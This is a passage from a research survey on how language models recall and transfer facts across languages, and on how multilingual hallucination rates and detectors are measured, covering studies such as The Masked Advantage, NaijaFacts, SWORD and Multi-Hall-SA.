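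These results assume that Wikipedia is a good guide to the rest of the training text. An English newspaper may well have mentioned Brad Pitt's German voice actor, and if so, some of what looks like transfer between languages is just the model learning the fact in English. Scores also vary greatly between tests, so no single rate describes how often a model transfers facts between languages. Qwen 2.5 7B has a transfer score of 23.5% on this test but about 75% on *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), which covers music, films and sport.

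Newer models still have trouble with ECLeKTic. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025), GPT-5 scored about 45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 44% and 47%, depending on the target languages. Adding English translations raised both models to between 51% and 55%. The paper probably calculates its transfer score differently from Goldman and colleagues, since GPT-5 would otherwise be far behind GPT-4o. These figures therefore can't show how much newer models have improved.

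### Separating skill in a language from access to local facts

If a model is generally worse at Chinese than at English but answers questions about China equally well in both, something must be making up for its weaker Chinese on those questions. Equal scores can therefore hide an advantage in recalling these facts in Chinese. In *The Masked Advantage* (June 2026), Zhang, Fei and colleagues set out to measure this advantage.

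The study covered 79 models and 13 languages, from Chinese and French to Nepali and Telugu. Each language had two sets of multiple-choice questions. The general set, from Global MMLU, needs no local knowledge. The local set comes from exams and other sources in the country itself, and native speakers confirmed that its questions required local knowledge. Models answered both sets in English and in the local language.

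The two sets differ in difficulty, so the researchers could not simply compare percentages. They used an item response model, a standard tool in exam research that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together:

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%. Each model gets four abilities, one for each combination of question set and language, while a question keeps the same difficulty in both languages. The study then defines three gaps:

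- **Global gap:** ability on general questions in the local language, minus ability on the same questions in English. This measures skill in the language.
- **Local gap:** the same subtraction for local questions. This mixes skill in the language with access to local facts.
- **Knowledge gap:** the local gap minus the global gap, which should leave only access to local facts.

For Chinese, the average global gap was −0.44 and the average local gap was +0.48, so the knowledge gap is

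0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92

If a model gets a general question right half the time in English, a gap of −0.44 means it would get that question right about 39% of the time in Chinese. For a local question that it also gets right half the time in English, a gap of +0.48 means it would be right about 62% of the time in Chinese. That figure would be about 72% if the model handled Chinese as well as English.

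No model did better on general questions in a local language than in English, and the average global gap was −0.79. Yet the knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations. In Telugu and Nepali, the two languages with the least text, the average global gap was −1.22 and the local gap was −0.27. The models still answered local questions better in English than in these two languages, but by much less than their general weakness in them would suggest.

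The local gap is therefore the relevant measure for someone choosing a language to ask in, because it includes the model's weakness in that language, which a user can't avoid. On average, the gap favoured Chinese and French and was negative or close to zero for most of the other languages. For the four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was positive in most languages. It also varied with where a model came from, and in Chinese it was +1.07 for Chinese models and +0.28 for the rest.

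Training a model for one language seems to improve its skill in that language more reliably than its access to knowledge. Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all had positive local gaps in the language they were adapted to. The knowledge gap was larger than in general models for the Greek and Polish models, but slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones.

### Does translation leave difficulty unchanged?

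The calculation assumes that translation doesn't change how hard a question is. If it does, the error counts twice, because the general questions were translated from English into the local language and the local questions were translated the other way. Suppose translation makes every question harder by an amount *t*. The general questions then look too hard in Chinese, which lowers the global gap by *t*, and the local questions look too hard in English, which raises the local gap by *t*. Subtracting the global gap from the local gap therefore gives a knowledge gap that is too large by 2*t*.

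To cancel out the Chinese figure of 0.92, *t* would have to be 0.46, enough to lower a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to 39%. That would be a large drop for translations that people had approved. Native speakers rated the English version of every local question, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those rated good. The share of seriously faulty translations was 2.4% for Chinese and highest for Nepali, at 7%.

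But the raters judged whether a translation kept the meaning, and a faithful translation can still be harder to answer than the original. For example, 青石 becomes "Tsing Shek" or "Qingshi" in English, spellings it shares with other Chinese names. Models may also have seen the general questions and their answers in English, and the Chinese exam questions and theirs in Chinese. They would then do better on the original wording of both sets, which would inflate the knowledge gap in the same way as *t*.

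INCLUDE-2.0 offers a rough check because all its questions were translated from the original language into English, so any uniform translation penalty cancels out. Converted to the same scale, its results for Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still show an advantage of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for the original language on locally documented facts. The models and questions differ from those behind the 0.92 figure, but these results suggest that the hidden advantage is real and that 0.92 may overstate it.

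The study also used only multiple-choice questions, but short-answer tests suggest the same pattern. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), which covers 31 languages, models usually answered local questions better in the local language than in English.

### When the fact is missing in every language

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite result with a different kind of fact. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions about official statistics, such as Nigeria's total fertility rate in 2023. The researchers added matching questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, then asked them all in five languages. The table gives average accuracy for eight models.

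| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In English, models scored 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the US or UK. On the Nigerian questions, they scored 9 points lower in Yorùbá than in English. There was no sign that asking in Yorùbá, a major language of Nigeria, helped them recall facts about the country. Even the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, never scored above 31% on the Nigerian questions in any language.

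A model might know a figure but be unable to write it in Yorùbá, so Afolabi and colleagues repeated the test with questions in the Nigerian languages and answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every language, so most of these facts are probably missing from the models. Many of the facts are not independent, however, because 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one survey report. A model that never learned that report will fail most of the test.

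The type of fact explains much of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. When Afolabi and colleagues asked their best model questions in English about all 54 African countries, it got 96% right on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. Many websites cover food, festivals and presidents, so models learn about them but can still fail to recall them in another language. A figure from a table in a survey report may appear in very few places. The opening date of a district library is much more like that figure than like a festival, and the language of the question may make little difference for such facts.

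### How a fact travels through the model

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) examined the layers of two older models, LLaMA2-7B and the much smaller BLOOM-560M, to find where recall fails. They used the logit lens, which translates the state of a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there.

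Take the question "What is the capital of Canada?" in Chinese. In LLaMA2, recall goes roughly as follows:

1. In the early and middle layers, the model works out which relation the question is about, here "capital of". By this point its internal state is similar whatever language the question is in.
2. From about layer 12 to layer 28, it retrieves the answer in a form that is largely independent of the question's language. In LLaMA2, whose training text was about 90% English, the logit lens mostly shows English words here, and "Ottawa" comes out near the top.
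3. In the last few layers, it converts the answer into the language of the question. Here LLaMA2 should produce 渥太华, but it produces 多伦多, which is Toronto.

To check the first two steps, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal states for pairs of questions in different languages. The states diverged at around layer 9 when the questions were about different relations, and at around layer 12 when they were about the same relation but different countries. When both questions were about the same fact, the states stayed similar until layer 28, when the model switched to the language of the answer.

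In the failures the researchers examined, the right answer moved up the model's ranking in the middle layers, just as it did in the successes, but a wrong answer overtook it during the final switch to the output language. Adding a shortcut around the last layers improved both accuracy and agreement between languages.

Wang and colleagues, however, looked only at facts that the model got right in English and wrong in another language, so the model already had the knowledge. Their work explains how a model can fail to produce a fact it has, but it can't show how often the fact is missing. The final switch is also unlikely to be where a model loses the date of the Tsing Shek library, because 1987 is written with the same digits in English and Chinese. If a model that learned the date in Chinese fails in English, the problem is more likely to be in the second step, where the English name of the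 library fails to bring up what the model learned under 青石. The improvement from naming the source language in ECLeKTic also suggests a problem at that step.

### Knowledge a model has but does not express

In *Fair Fact-Checking* (September 2026), Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap between languages comes from missing knowledge and how much from a failure to express knowledge the models have. They gave eight open-weight models 1,500 claims, half of them true, in eight languages and asked them to label each one TRUE or FALSE. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

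The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether the claim is true. If the probe does well where the model's own answers are poor, the model contains information that it does not use in its answers.

| | English | Average of the other seven languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the internal state | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.026 |
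| The model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.046 |
| Lost between the two | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.021 |

Of the total gap of 0.046, a little over half comes from weaker information inside the model and the rest from a greater failure to use it. (The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) The failure to use information can be very large in a small model. In Arabic, Llama-3B scored 0.523, close to guessing, while the probe reached 0.871.

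To recover the lost part, Ahmad and colleagues developed a correction called RoSh, short for "rotation" and "shift". They suggest that a model may arrange true and false claims as neatly in Arabic as in English, but along a different direction from the one its output depends on. Using 750 claims in both languages, they calculated the rotation and shift that best align the two arrangements. They then applied these at up to three layers while the model was answering, without changing its parameters.

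RoSh closed 75% of the gap on average, and Llama-3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. The rotation RoSh applies can't add information about which claims are true, so the gains have to come from information already in the model. Using random rotations of the same size or matching claims to the wrong translations made results much worse.

In practice, the benefit is smaller than 75% sounds. Average accuracy outside English rose from 72.7% to 75.7%. Two of the larger models, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, had almost no gap to close. DeepSeek-67B remained poor in Arabic, improving only from 0.642 to 0.658.

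The claims also limit what we can learn from the study about local facts. Nearly three-quarters are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages, and they come from fixed templates whose translations the researchers did not check. Some of the Polish claims are ungrammatical, so bad sentences could explain part of the "weaker information" outside English. As with multiple choice, a model may also recognise a true statement without being able to produce it.

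### Agreeing with false statements

Ahmad and colleagues used AUROC because it is unaffected by a model's general tendency to answer TRUE or FALSE. That tendency does affect users, for instance when they ask a model to confirm that the library opened in 1992. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models reject false statements in *SWORD*. They took 500 facts from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object, sometimes at random and sometimes with a plausible alternative. A language model then wrote all 2,500 statements in eight languages.

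On true statements, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B appeared slightly better in Korean than in German. On false ones it was far worse.

| LLaMA 3.1 8B | German | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts true statements | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Rejects a plausible wrong subject | 55.6% | 29.4% |
| Rejects a plausible wrong object | 58.0% | 29.8% |

A model that answered "true" to everything would score 100% on the first row and zero on the others, and LLaMA leans towards this pattern in Korean. Averaging the first two rows cancels out a simple preference for one answer. The average is about 71% in German and 59% in Korean, so the model is also worse at telling true from false in Korean.

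Other models lean the opposite way. Qwen3-14B accepted only 21.6% of the true statements in Korean and 24.5% in Japanese. It looked good at rejecting false statements in those languages only because it rejected most statements. A test with only true statements, or only false ones, would have produced a very misleading ranking of these models.

In 59 of 80 comparisons, models were at least as accurate at rejecting plausible falsehoods as random ones. Park and colleagues suggest that models' answers depend partly on whether the combination of names is familiar, and become erratic when it isn't. If they are right, answers would also be erratic for statements about places that rarely appear in the training data. SWORD can't confirm this, because it uses only facts whose names Wikidata lists in all eight languages.

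Most of the models were small, and Meta doesn't list Korean or Japanese among LLaMA 3.1's supported languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no such gap between European and Asian languages, but it also wrote the statements, which may have helped it.

### Training models to give the same answer in every language

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared ways of training a model to use what it knows in more languages. Their dataset has 58,807 facts as multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. They worked with two models of 7 billion parameters, OLMo 2, which learned mostly from English, and the more multilingual Qwen 2.5.

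Before any extra training, Qwen was right in all 12 languages on only 5.3% of the facts, and wrong in all 12 on 1.7%. On this test, a right answer in one language is very weak evidence that the model knew the fact, because random guessing among four options would get all 12 wrong only about 3% of the time.

The results from questions without answer options are more informative. Von Rad and colleagues took these questions from Wang and colleagues' work on layers. OLMo 2 answered 62.9% correctly in English but only 9.8% in Chinese and 7.9% in Arabic, so the carry-over from English hypothesized in the theory section was very weak here, even for well-documented facts.

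The researchers then tried four kinds of training:

- **Supervised training** gives the model the right answer separately in each language.
- **DCO** makes the model spread its probability over the options in the same way in every language.
- **CM-Align** uses the model's behaviour in English as a guide for the other languages.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewards right answers, with a bonus when all 12 languages are right.

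The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions without answer options. "New languages" are those not included in the training. The last row reports a separate experiment in which the models were trained on 235 million tokens of parallel translations, mostly of TED talks.

| Training | OLMo 2, trained languages | OLMo 2, new languages | Qwen 2.5, trained languages | Qwen 2.5, new languages |
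|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 24.6% | 13.3% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Supervised | +1.3 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +6.3 | +4.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +11.8 | +8.9 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +8.4 | +5.9 | +9.4 | +8.2 |
| Parallel translations only | −7.5 | −5.0 | −8.8 | −12.0 |

Supervised training produced the largest gains on PolyFact's multiple-choice questions but improved free-form answers only slightly, so the models seem to have learned the question format more than how to retrieve facts. Copying English worked best for OLMo 2, which is most accurate in English. Reinforcement learning worked best for Qwen and also raised OLMo 2's Arabic score from 7.9% to 20.7%, which is still far below its English score.

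Training on parallel text made both models worse at giving free-form answers. Earlier work had found that such training improves translation, so it was reasonable to expect it to help with the final switch between languages. Von Rad and colleagues think the training disrupted the way the models write but left their knowledge intact. This explanation fits OLMo 2, whose multiple-choice scores barely changed, but is less convincing for Qwen, which also lost between 3 and 5 points on multiple choice.

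### Steering and routing

Because retraining is expensive, Manev (2026) looked for ways to change a model's behaviour while it answers, in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*. Manev wanted Google's Gemma 3 12B to answer an English question as it would answer the same question in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. One method was to instruct the model to take the perspective of someone from the relevant language community. Another, activation steering, was to add a calculated direction to the model's internal state. A third was to train small add-on modules.

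The instruction and activation steering each brought the English answers closer to the target language's answers in eight of nine comparisons, and the add-on modules did so in all nine. Manev still judged the instruction best overall because it worked on a wider range of questions and carried less risk of damaging answers about ordinary facts. Anyone using a chatbot can try the instruction by adding a sentence to the question.

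The score records only whether the English answers moved towards the Bulgarian ones, so none of this measures whether the answers are true. If the model is wrong in Bulgarian, successful steering would make it wrong in English too. Some of Manev's questions also have more than one defensible answer, such as the nationality of someone with two passports.

Routing means choosing the language in which a model is most likely to answer correctly. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a router that learns which languages give the best answers for each topic and region. The router is used only during training, when the model tries a question in several languages and the better answers shape what it learns. The best language is not always the obvious one. In one example about Greek etiquette, the English and Chinese answers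 repeated a common misconception, while the Arabic answer was correct.

Routing raised a small Qwen model's average score across five tests from 28.6 to 32.2, compared with 30.4 for similar training without routing. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 24.9 to 38.3. On regional exam questions from a shorter version of the original INCLUDE, it rose only from 31.1 to 31.5. Guo and colleagues provide good evidence that trying several languages can improve training, but very little evidence that it helps a model recall local facts.

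A simpler form of routing would translate each question into the best language before answering it. Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures, the best language would usually be Chinese for a question about China but English for one about Nepal, even though the hidden advantage favours Nepali. For the Tsing Shek library, a user could ask in both Chinese and English and compare the dates. At least one date is wrong if they differ, but the model may have made the same guess twice if they match.

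## Counting invented statements in long answers

In a long answer, a model can add false details that nobody asked for. Several studies have measured how often this happens in different languages, but two of the main ones disagree about whether the problem is worse in low-resource languages.

In this section, a hallucination rate is the share of text that a chosen reference does not support. Researchers often use this as a stand-in for the share that is false. Some of the detector studies, and a South African study on government services, deal directly with false statements.

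### How researchers calculate a hallucination rate

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose reference texts, usually Wikipedia articles.
2. Have a model answer questions about them.
3. Mark the words in each answer that the reference does not support.
4. Divide the marked words by all the words, or divide the answers that contain a marked word by all the answers.

Human marking is expensive. Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, spent $4,581 on it in five languages, while GPT-4 produced marked examples for about $77 per language. Most studies therefore use either a detector, which is a smaller model trained to spot unsupported words, or a general-purpose language model as judge.

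Detectors make mistakes, and ul Islam and colleagues correct for them with two figures. Precision is the share of marked words that really are unsupported. Recall is the share of unsupported words that the detector marks. Their estimate is

rate = (precision × marked words) / (recall × all words)

Suppose a detector marks 60 words in a 1,000-word answer, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%. About 48 of the marked words are real errors, and these are half of all the errors, so the estimate is 96 errors, or 9.6%. (In practice the studies count tokens instead of words.)

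### Two studies with different answers

Ul Islam and colleagues put 51,133 questions in 30 languages to 11 open-weight models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles in each language, and the models answered without seeing the articles. The average share of invented tokens ranged from 7% to 12% across models. A language's rate did not correlate with the number of articles in its Wikipedia or with its share of the Common Crawl web archive. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%.

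Smaller models had higher rates overall. So did models that officially support more languages, though that correlation rests on only a few model families.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found the opposite pattern across languages. Their test, MultiWikiQHalluA, pairs Wikipedia articles with questions whose answers appear word for word in the text. They released training data for detectors in 215 languages but tested models in only four, with 1,000 questions in each. In the table, the first figure is the share of tokens the detector marked, and the second is the share of answers with at least one marked token.

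| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3% / 7% | 9% / 17% | 17% / 52% | 36% / 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1% / 2% | 3% / 4% | 8% / 12% | 17% / 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 8% / 13% | 20% / 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% / 1% | 5% / 6% | 7% / 9% | 18% / 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 7% / 8% | 15% / 19% |

Every model has its lowest rates in English and its highest in Icelandic. The 60% figure comes from a tiny model that few people would use to look up facts, but even the 70-billion-parameter model has a marked token in 19% of its Icelandic answers, compared with 3% in English.

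In an earlier study, *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had models write biographies in 19 languages and compared them with Wikipedia. They found that hallucination rates varied, especially between high- and low-resource languages.

### Errors per word and errors per answer

Counting unsupported words per answer can rank two languages differently from counting them as a share of all words. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-word answer in English with 40 unsupported words, and a 200-word answer in Icelandic with 15. The English answer has more unsupported words, but they make up 4% of its text, compared with 7.5% of the Icelandic answer.

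Counting answers can reverse the ranking again. Suppose each claim takes 40 words, so that the English answers contain 25 claims and the Icelandic ones five. If 4% of the English claims and 7.5% of the Icelandic ones are unsupported, and errors occur independently, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is

English: 1 − 0.96²⁵ ≈ 64%

Icelandic: 1 − 0.925⁵ ≈ 32%

English now looks twice as bad, but only because its answers are longer. The rate per word or per claim is more useful to a reader who wants one detail from an answer, while the rate per answer is more useful to someone who plans to publish whole answers unchecked.

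In Thoresen and Smart's Icelandic results, Cogito-Qwen-32B does slightly worse than Qwen3-14B per token (18% against 17%) but much better per answer (18% against 26%).

Ul Islam and colleagues found that models write longer answers in high-resource languages. Those answers contain more unsupported tokens in total, but not a higher proportion of them, so counting errors without adjusting for length would make models look less reliable in those languages. The choice of denominator can't explain why the two studies disagree, however, because Thoresen and Smart found the highest rates in Icelandic on both measures.

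### What could explain the clash

The studies differ in almost everything else:

| | Ul Islam and colleagues | Thoresen and Smart |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 30, without English | English, German, Danish, Icelandic |
| Models | 11, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters | 5, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters |
| What the model receives | The question only | The question and the article |
| Reference text | The opening section of a Wikipedia article | A Wikipedia article |
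| Detector's training | Errors planted by GPT-4, then machine-translated | Errors planted by GPT-5-mini in each language |
| Correction for detector mistakes | Yes | No |

German is the only language in both studies, so neither contradicts the other about any particular language. They could both be right.

The most likely explanation is that the studies used different tasks. Thoresen and Smart gave the models the article, so a model that reads Icelandic poorly will make more mistakes even though the article contains the answer. In English, models find the answer nearly every time. Ul Islam and colleagues tested what models remembered, which also depends on how obscure the questions are. They drew each language's questions from its own Wikipedia. As with KoLasSimpleQA, articles from a very large Wikipedia may be about more obscure subjects. If so, the questions were easier in languages with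 smaller Wikipedias, which could have hidden a real gap between languages.

The selection of languages and articles probably hid some of it too. Ul Islam and colleagues had planned to include more low-resource languages, but GPT-4 and Gemini wrote languages such as Amharic and Hausa too poorly to produce the test data. They also used only articles of at least 2,000 characters with a history of collaborative editing. Their finding therefore applies to fairly well-documented subjects in languages that GPT-4 could already write. Thoresen and Smart cover only four languages, too few to establish a general relationship with the amount of text online. All four are Germanic, so large differences in grammar or script are less likely to explain the result.

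Model size seems a poor explanation, since the gap between English and Icelandic appears at every size from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

Vague answers could also make a low-resource language look better in a closed-book test. "The library serves the local community" would lower the rate because a detector is unlikely to mark anything in it, and so would "I don't know." Dividing by the number of words corrects for short answers but not for uninformative ones, and ul Islam and colleagues did not measure how much of the requested information the answers contained.

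### How the detector changes the ranking

Hebrew's high rate depends heavily on the correction for detector mistakes. On test answers in which GPT-4 had planted errors, the detector found 33% of the unsupported tokens in Hebrew and 69% in Sindhi. Its precision was about 82% in both languages, so the correction multiplies the Hebrew count by 2.5 and the Sindhi count by only 1.2. Dividing the published rates by these factors shows that the detector marked roughly 6.7% of Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of Sindhi tokens. Most of the 11-point gap therefore comes from the correction.

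The correction is right in principle, because a detector that misses two-thirds of the errors would otherwise make Hebrew answers look far too reliable. But it assumes that the detector misses natural errors as often as planted ones. If natural Hebrew errors are easier to find, the 16.8% estimate is much too high. Recall was also low in Cantonese, at 49%, so the Cantonese estimates need similar caution.

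Ul Islam and colleagues checked this assumption in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, where people had marked the unsupported words. Rates based on the human marking and on GPT-4's own labels had a correlation of 0.83, but they would probably correlate anyway because both use the same detector counts. Switching from GPT-4's labels to human ones lowers the German rate by about a third relative to the Arabic rate, which is enough to change the order of languages with similar scores. The human marking was also not fully independent of GPT-4, since annotators had to agree with at least 40% of its labels in a trial to join the study.

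By contrast, Thoresen and Smart did not correct their rates, and they warn that their detector may raise too many false alarms in lower-resource languages. The detector's accuracy on planted errors was about 90% in both German and Danish, so detector error probably doesn't explain the gap between those two languages. They don't report its accuracy in Icelandic.

They also point out that text in low-resource languages tends to break into more tokens, which gives the detector more chances to mark something. This should affect the rate per answer most. If a detector wrongly marks 2% of tokens at random, about 18% of ten-token answers will contain at least one false alarm, rising to 33% if the same answers take twenty tokens. The effect on the rate per token is less clear, because extra tokens increase the total as well as the number marked.

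### Do detectors work in low-resource languages?

A detector may still work reasonably well in a language that the model handles badly. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked four models short-answer and multiple-choice questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. When asked for the capital of Irion County, Texas, Llama 70B correctly answered Mertzon in English and German but named other towns in Hindi and Bengali.

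On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy was 77% in English and about two-thirds lower in Urdu. The best type of detector, which uses a model's internal state, declined much less. Its AUROC, the measure Ahmad and colleagues used for true and false claims, fell from 0.79 in English to about 0.70 in Urdu. Datta and colleagues suggest that detecting a wrong answer is easier than producing the right one, because a detector has only two possible labels, while a model generating an answer has thousands of possible tokens.

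This held only if the detector had training examples in the language. When Datta and colleagues trained one version on English alone, its AUROC on capitals fell from 0.80 in English to about 0.52 in Urdu, which is hardly better than guessing. Training on all five languages together recovered most of the loss. This result supports the decision by ul Islam and colleagues, and by Thoresen and Smart, to train their detectors on the languages they tested.

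A stable AUROC doesn't make hallucination rates comparable between languages, because the rates depend on a cut-off for what counts as wrong and AUROC doesn't. The same cut-off might catch most errors in English and miss many in Urdu. The labels were also less accurate outside English. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer letter for letter, which matched human judgement in more than 95% of English cases but only about 88% in the other languages.

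Detection gets noticeably worse in languages with even less text. In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) tested a detector that tracks a model's internal state through its layers. They used Gemini to translate English questions and answers, including some false answers, into three other languages. The AUROC scores are for one of their two datasets, with Mistral-7B as the underlying model.

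| Language | New detector | Best earlier detector |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.954 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.921 |
| Bengali | 0.891 | 0.784 |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.623 |

The Bengali score is about 9% below the English one, which is broadly in line with Datta and colleagues' results. The Amharic score is 20% lower. Some of that drop may come from bad translation, since the researchers checked the Amharic only by translating samples back into English.

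### Language models as judges

When a language model does the marking, its accuracy depends on its skill in the language. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a correct text and a version with one planted error, and asked whether the error was a wrong name, a wrong relationship or an invented statement. On answers to questions, GPT-4o was right 88.6% of the time in English, 85.1% in Arabic, 84.6% in Turkish and 81.2% in Hindi. On summaries of conversations, it was right 80.2% of the time in English and 71.6% in Hindi. Hindi was the hardest language for all 14 models.

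These scores probably overstate the models' ability to detect errors, because the models were told that an error was present and were given the correct version for comparison. GPT-4o had also inserted the errors itself, yet it identified only 74% of invented statements in English answers and 67% in Hindi ones, compared with 96% and 90% of wrong names. Invented statements are a particular problem in long answers. For example, a model might add an architect to a description of the Tsing Shek library when the reference names no architect to check against.

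Judges also disagree more in low-resource languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compares four judging models in 27 languages, using nine ways of instructing them. The judges' rankings of the nine methods had a correlation of 0.46 for translations in high-resource languages, but 0.04, or almost no agreement, in low-resource languages. The study also cites work by Fu and Liu, who had models score equivalent texts in 25 languages. The scores had an average kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and larger models were no more consistent.

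Model judges also sometimes disagree with people. According to a review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), one model agreed very little with human judges in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. Models and people agreed more when choosing the better of two answers than when grading a single answer. This evidence is indirect because it comes from grading translations rather than checking facts, but it is still a good reason to have people who know the language check a sample of a judge's decisions before anyone relies on the rate of invented statements.

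### Government information in South African languages

Most of these tests use translated English material or general encyclopedia articles. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) used the South African government's public services website, which covers subjects such as identity documents, driving licences and unemployment insurance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted statements that appeared both in English and in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi or Sesotho, then inserted the same error in both versions. For example, it changed the deadline for claiming unemployment insurance from six months to two years.

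The test has 3,500 statements in each language, half of them false. Four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters had to label each statement as true or false without any documents. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Model | English | isiZulu | isiXhosa | Sepedi | Sesotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 71.3 | 73.2 |
| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
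| T0++ | 76.2 | 64.4 | 68.2 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 55.4 | 59.2 | 51.2 | 53.4 |

The average drop from English ranged from 8.5 points in isiXhosa to 16.1 in Sepedi. With this many statements, drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

In most of the extra mistakes, the models accepted a false statement. They missed 22% of the false statements they had caught in English, but wrongly rejected only 5% of the true statements they had accepted in English. LLaMA 3.1 8B similarly tended to accept false statements in Korean in the SWORD test.

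A judge with this tendency would make answers in a low-resource language look more accurate than they are. Suppose 10% of claims are false in both English and Sepedi, and the judge catches 80% of the false ones in English but only 60% in Sepedi. If it never flags a true claim as false, the measured rates would be 8% and 6%, so the Sepedi answers would appear more reliable.

Giving the models relevant facts from a database reduced the gap with English by 59% on average. Ralethe and Buys describe this as an upper limit, because a real search would often return the wrong facts or none. The facts helped most with errors in names of people and organisations, while errors in numbers were the easiest to catch even without them.

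Multi-Hall-SA measures how well models recognise false statements, not how often they write them. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, which often come several at a time. Every statement exists in English on an official website, so the test covers locally important public information that is better documented than the records of a small district library.

### Small tests in Burmese and Armenian

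In *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026) show how a model can get a low hallucination rate by giving vague answers. They asked models 99 questions in Burmese about mpox, a viral disease. Another model then classified each answer as supported by the reference answer, contradicting it, or neither. The hallucination rate was the share of answers classified as contradicting the reference.

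With no example answers in the prompt, SeaLLM 1.5B, a small model for Southeast Asian languages, had a contradiction rate of 5%, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. But 40% to 50% of SeaLLM's answers were very generic. Asked who was most at risk of catching mpox, it answered "diseases, symptoms, and other disease contacts only". A vague answer usually counts as "neither", which adds to the total without adding a contradiction. The difference between SeaLLM and Gemini is also only about six answers.

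For Armenian, Trivedi and colleagues used the first 50 questions from a larger set and had people check the automatic labels. When Llama 3.1 70B answered from a supplied paragraph, the classifier labelled 13 of its answers (26%) as contradictions. The human check found that nine answers with that label were correct. The classifier also counted an answer of weightlifting as supported when the reference answer was wrestling. Some of the published figures are inconsistent too. Gemini's rate of 30% implies 15 contradictions, but the human check lists 17 correct answers with that label.

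The automatic rates are therefore poor estimates of how often these models are wrong in Armenian. The study also provides little evidence about local facts in either language, because the Burmese questions are about a disease found in many countries and the Armenian examples are about subjects such as Estonia's Olympic medals and Victoria Falls. Even with perfect labels, 50 questions would give only a rough estimate. A measured rate of 30% would be compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 44%.

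## Mixed-language questions and sources

A Hong Kong resident types 青石 public library 係幾時 open 㗎？ into a chatbot that searches the web, to ask when the library opened. Language can cause three separate problems. The model may misunderstand the mix of Cantonese and English. The search may miss the Chinese district minutes because part of the question is in English. Or the search may return both the minutes and an English page with a different date, and the model then has to handle the conflict. Researchers have studied each problem separately, mostly in other languages.

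Most of these studies count right and wrong answers, without separating false answers from unsupported ones.

### Foreign words in English, and English words in other languages

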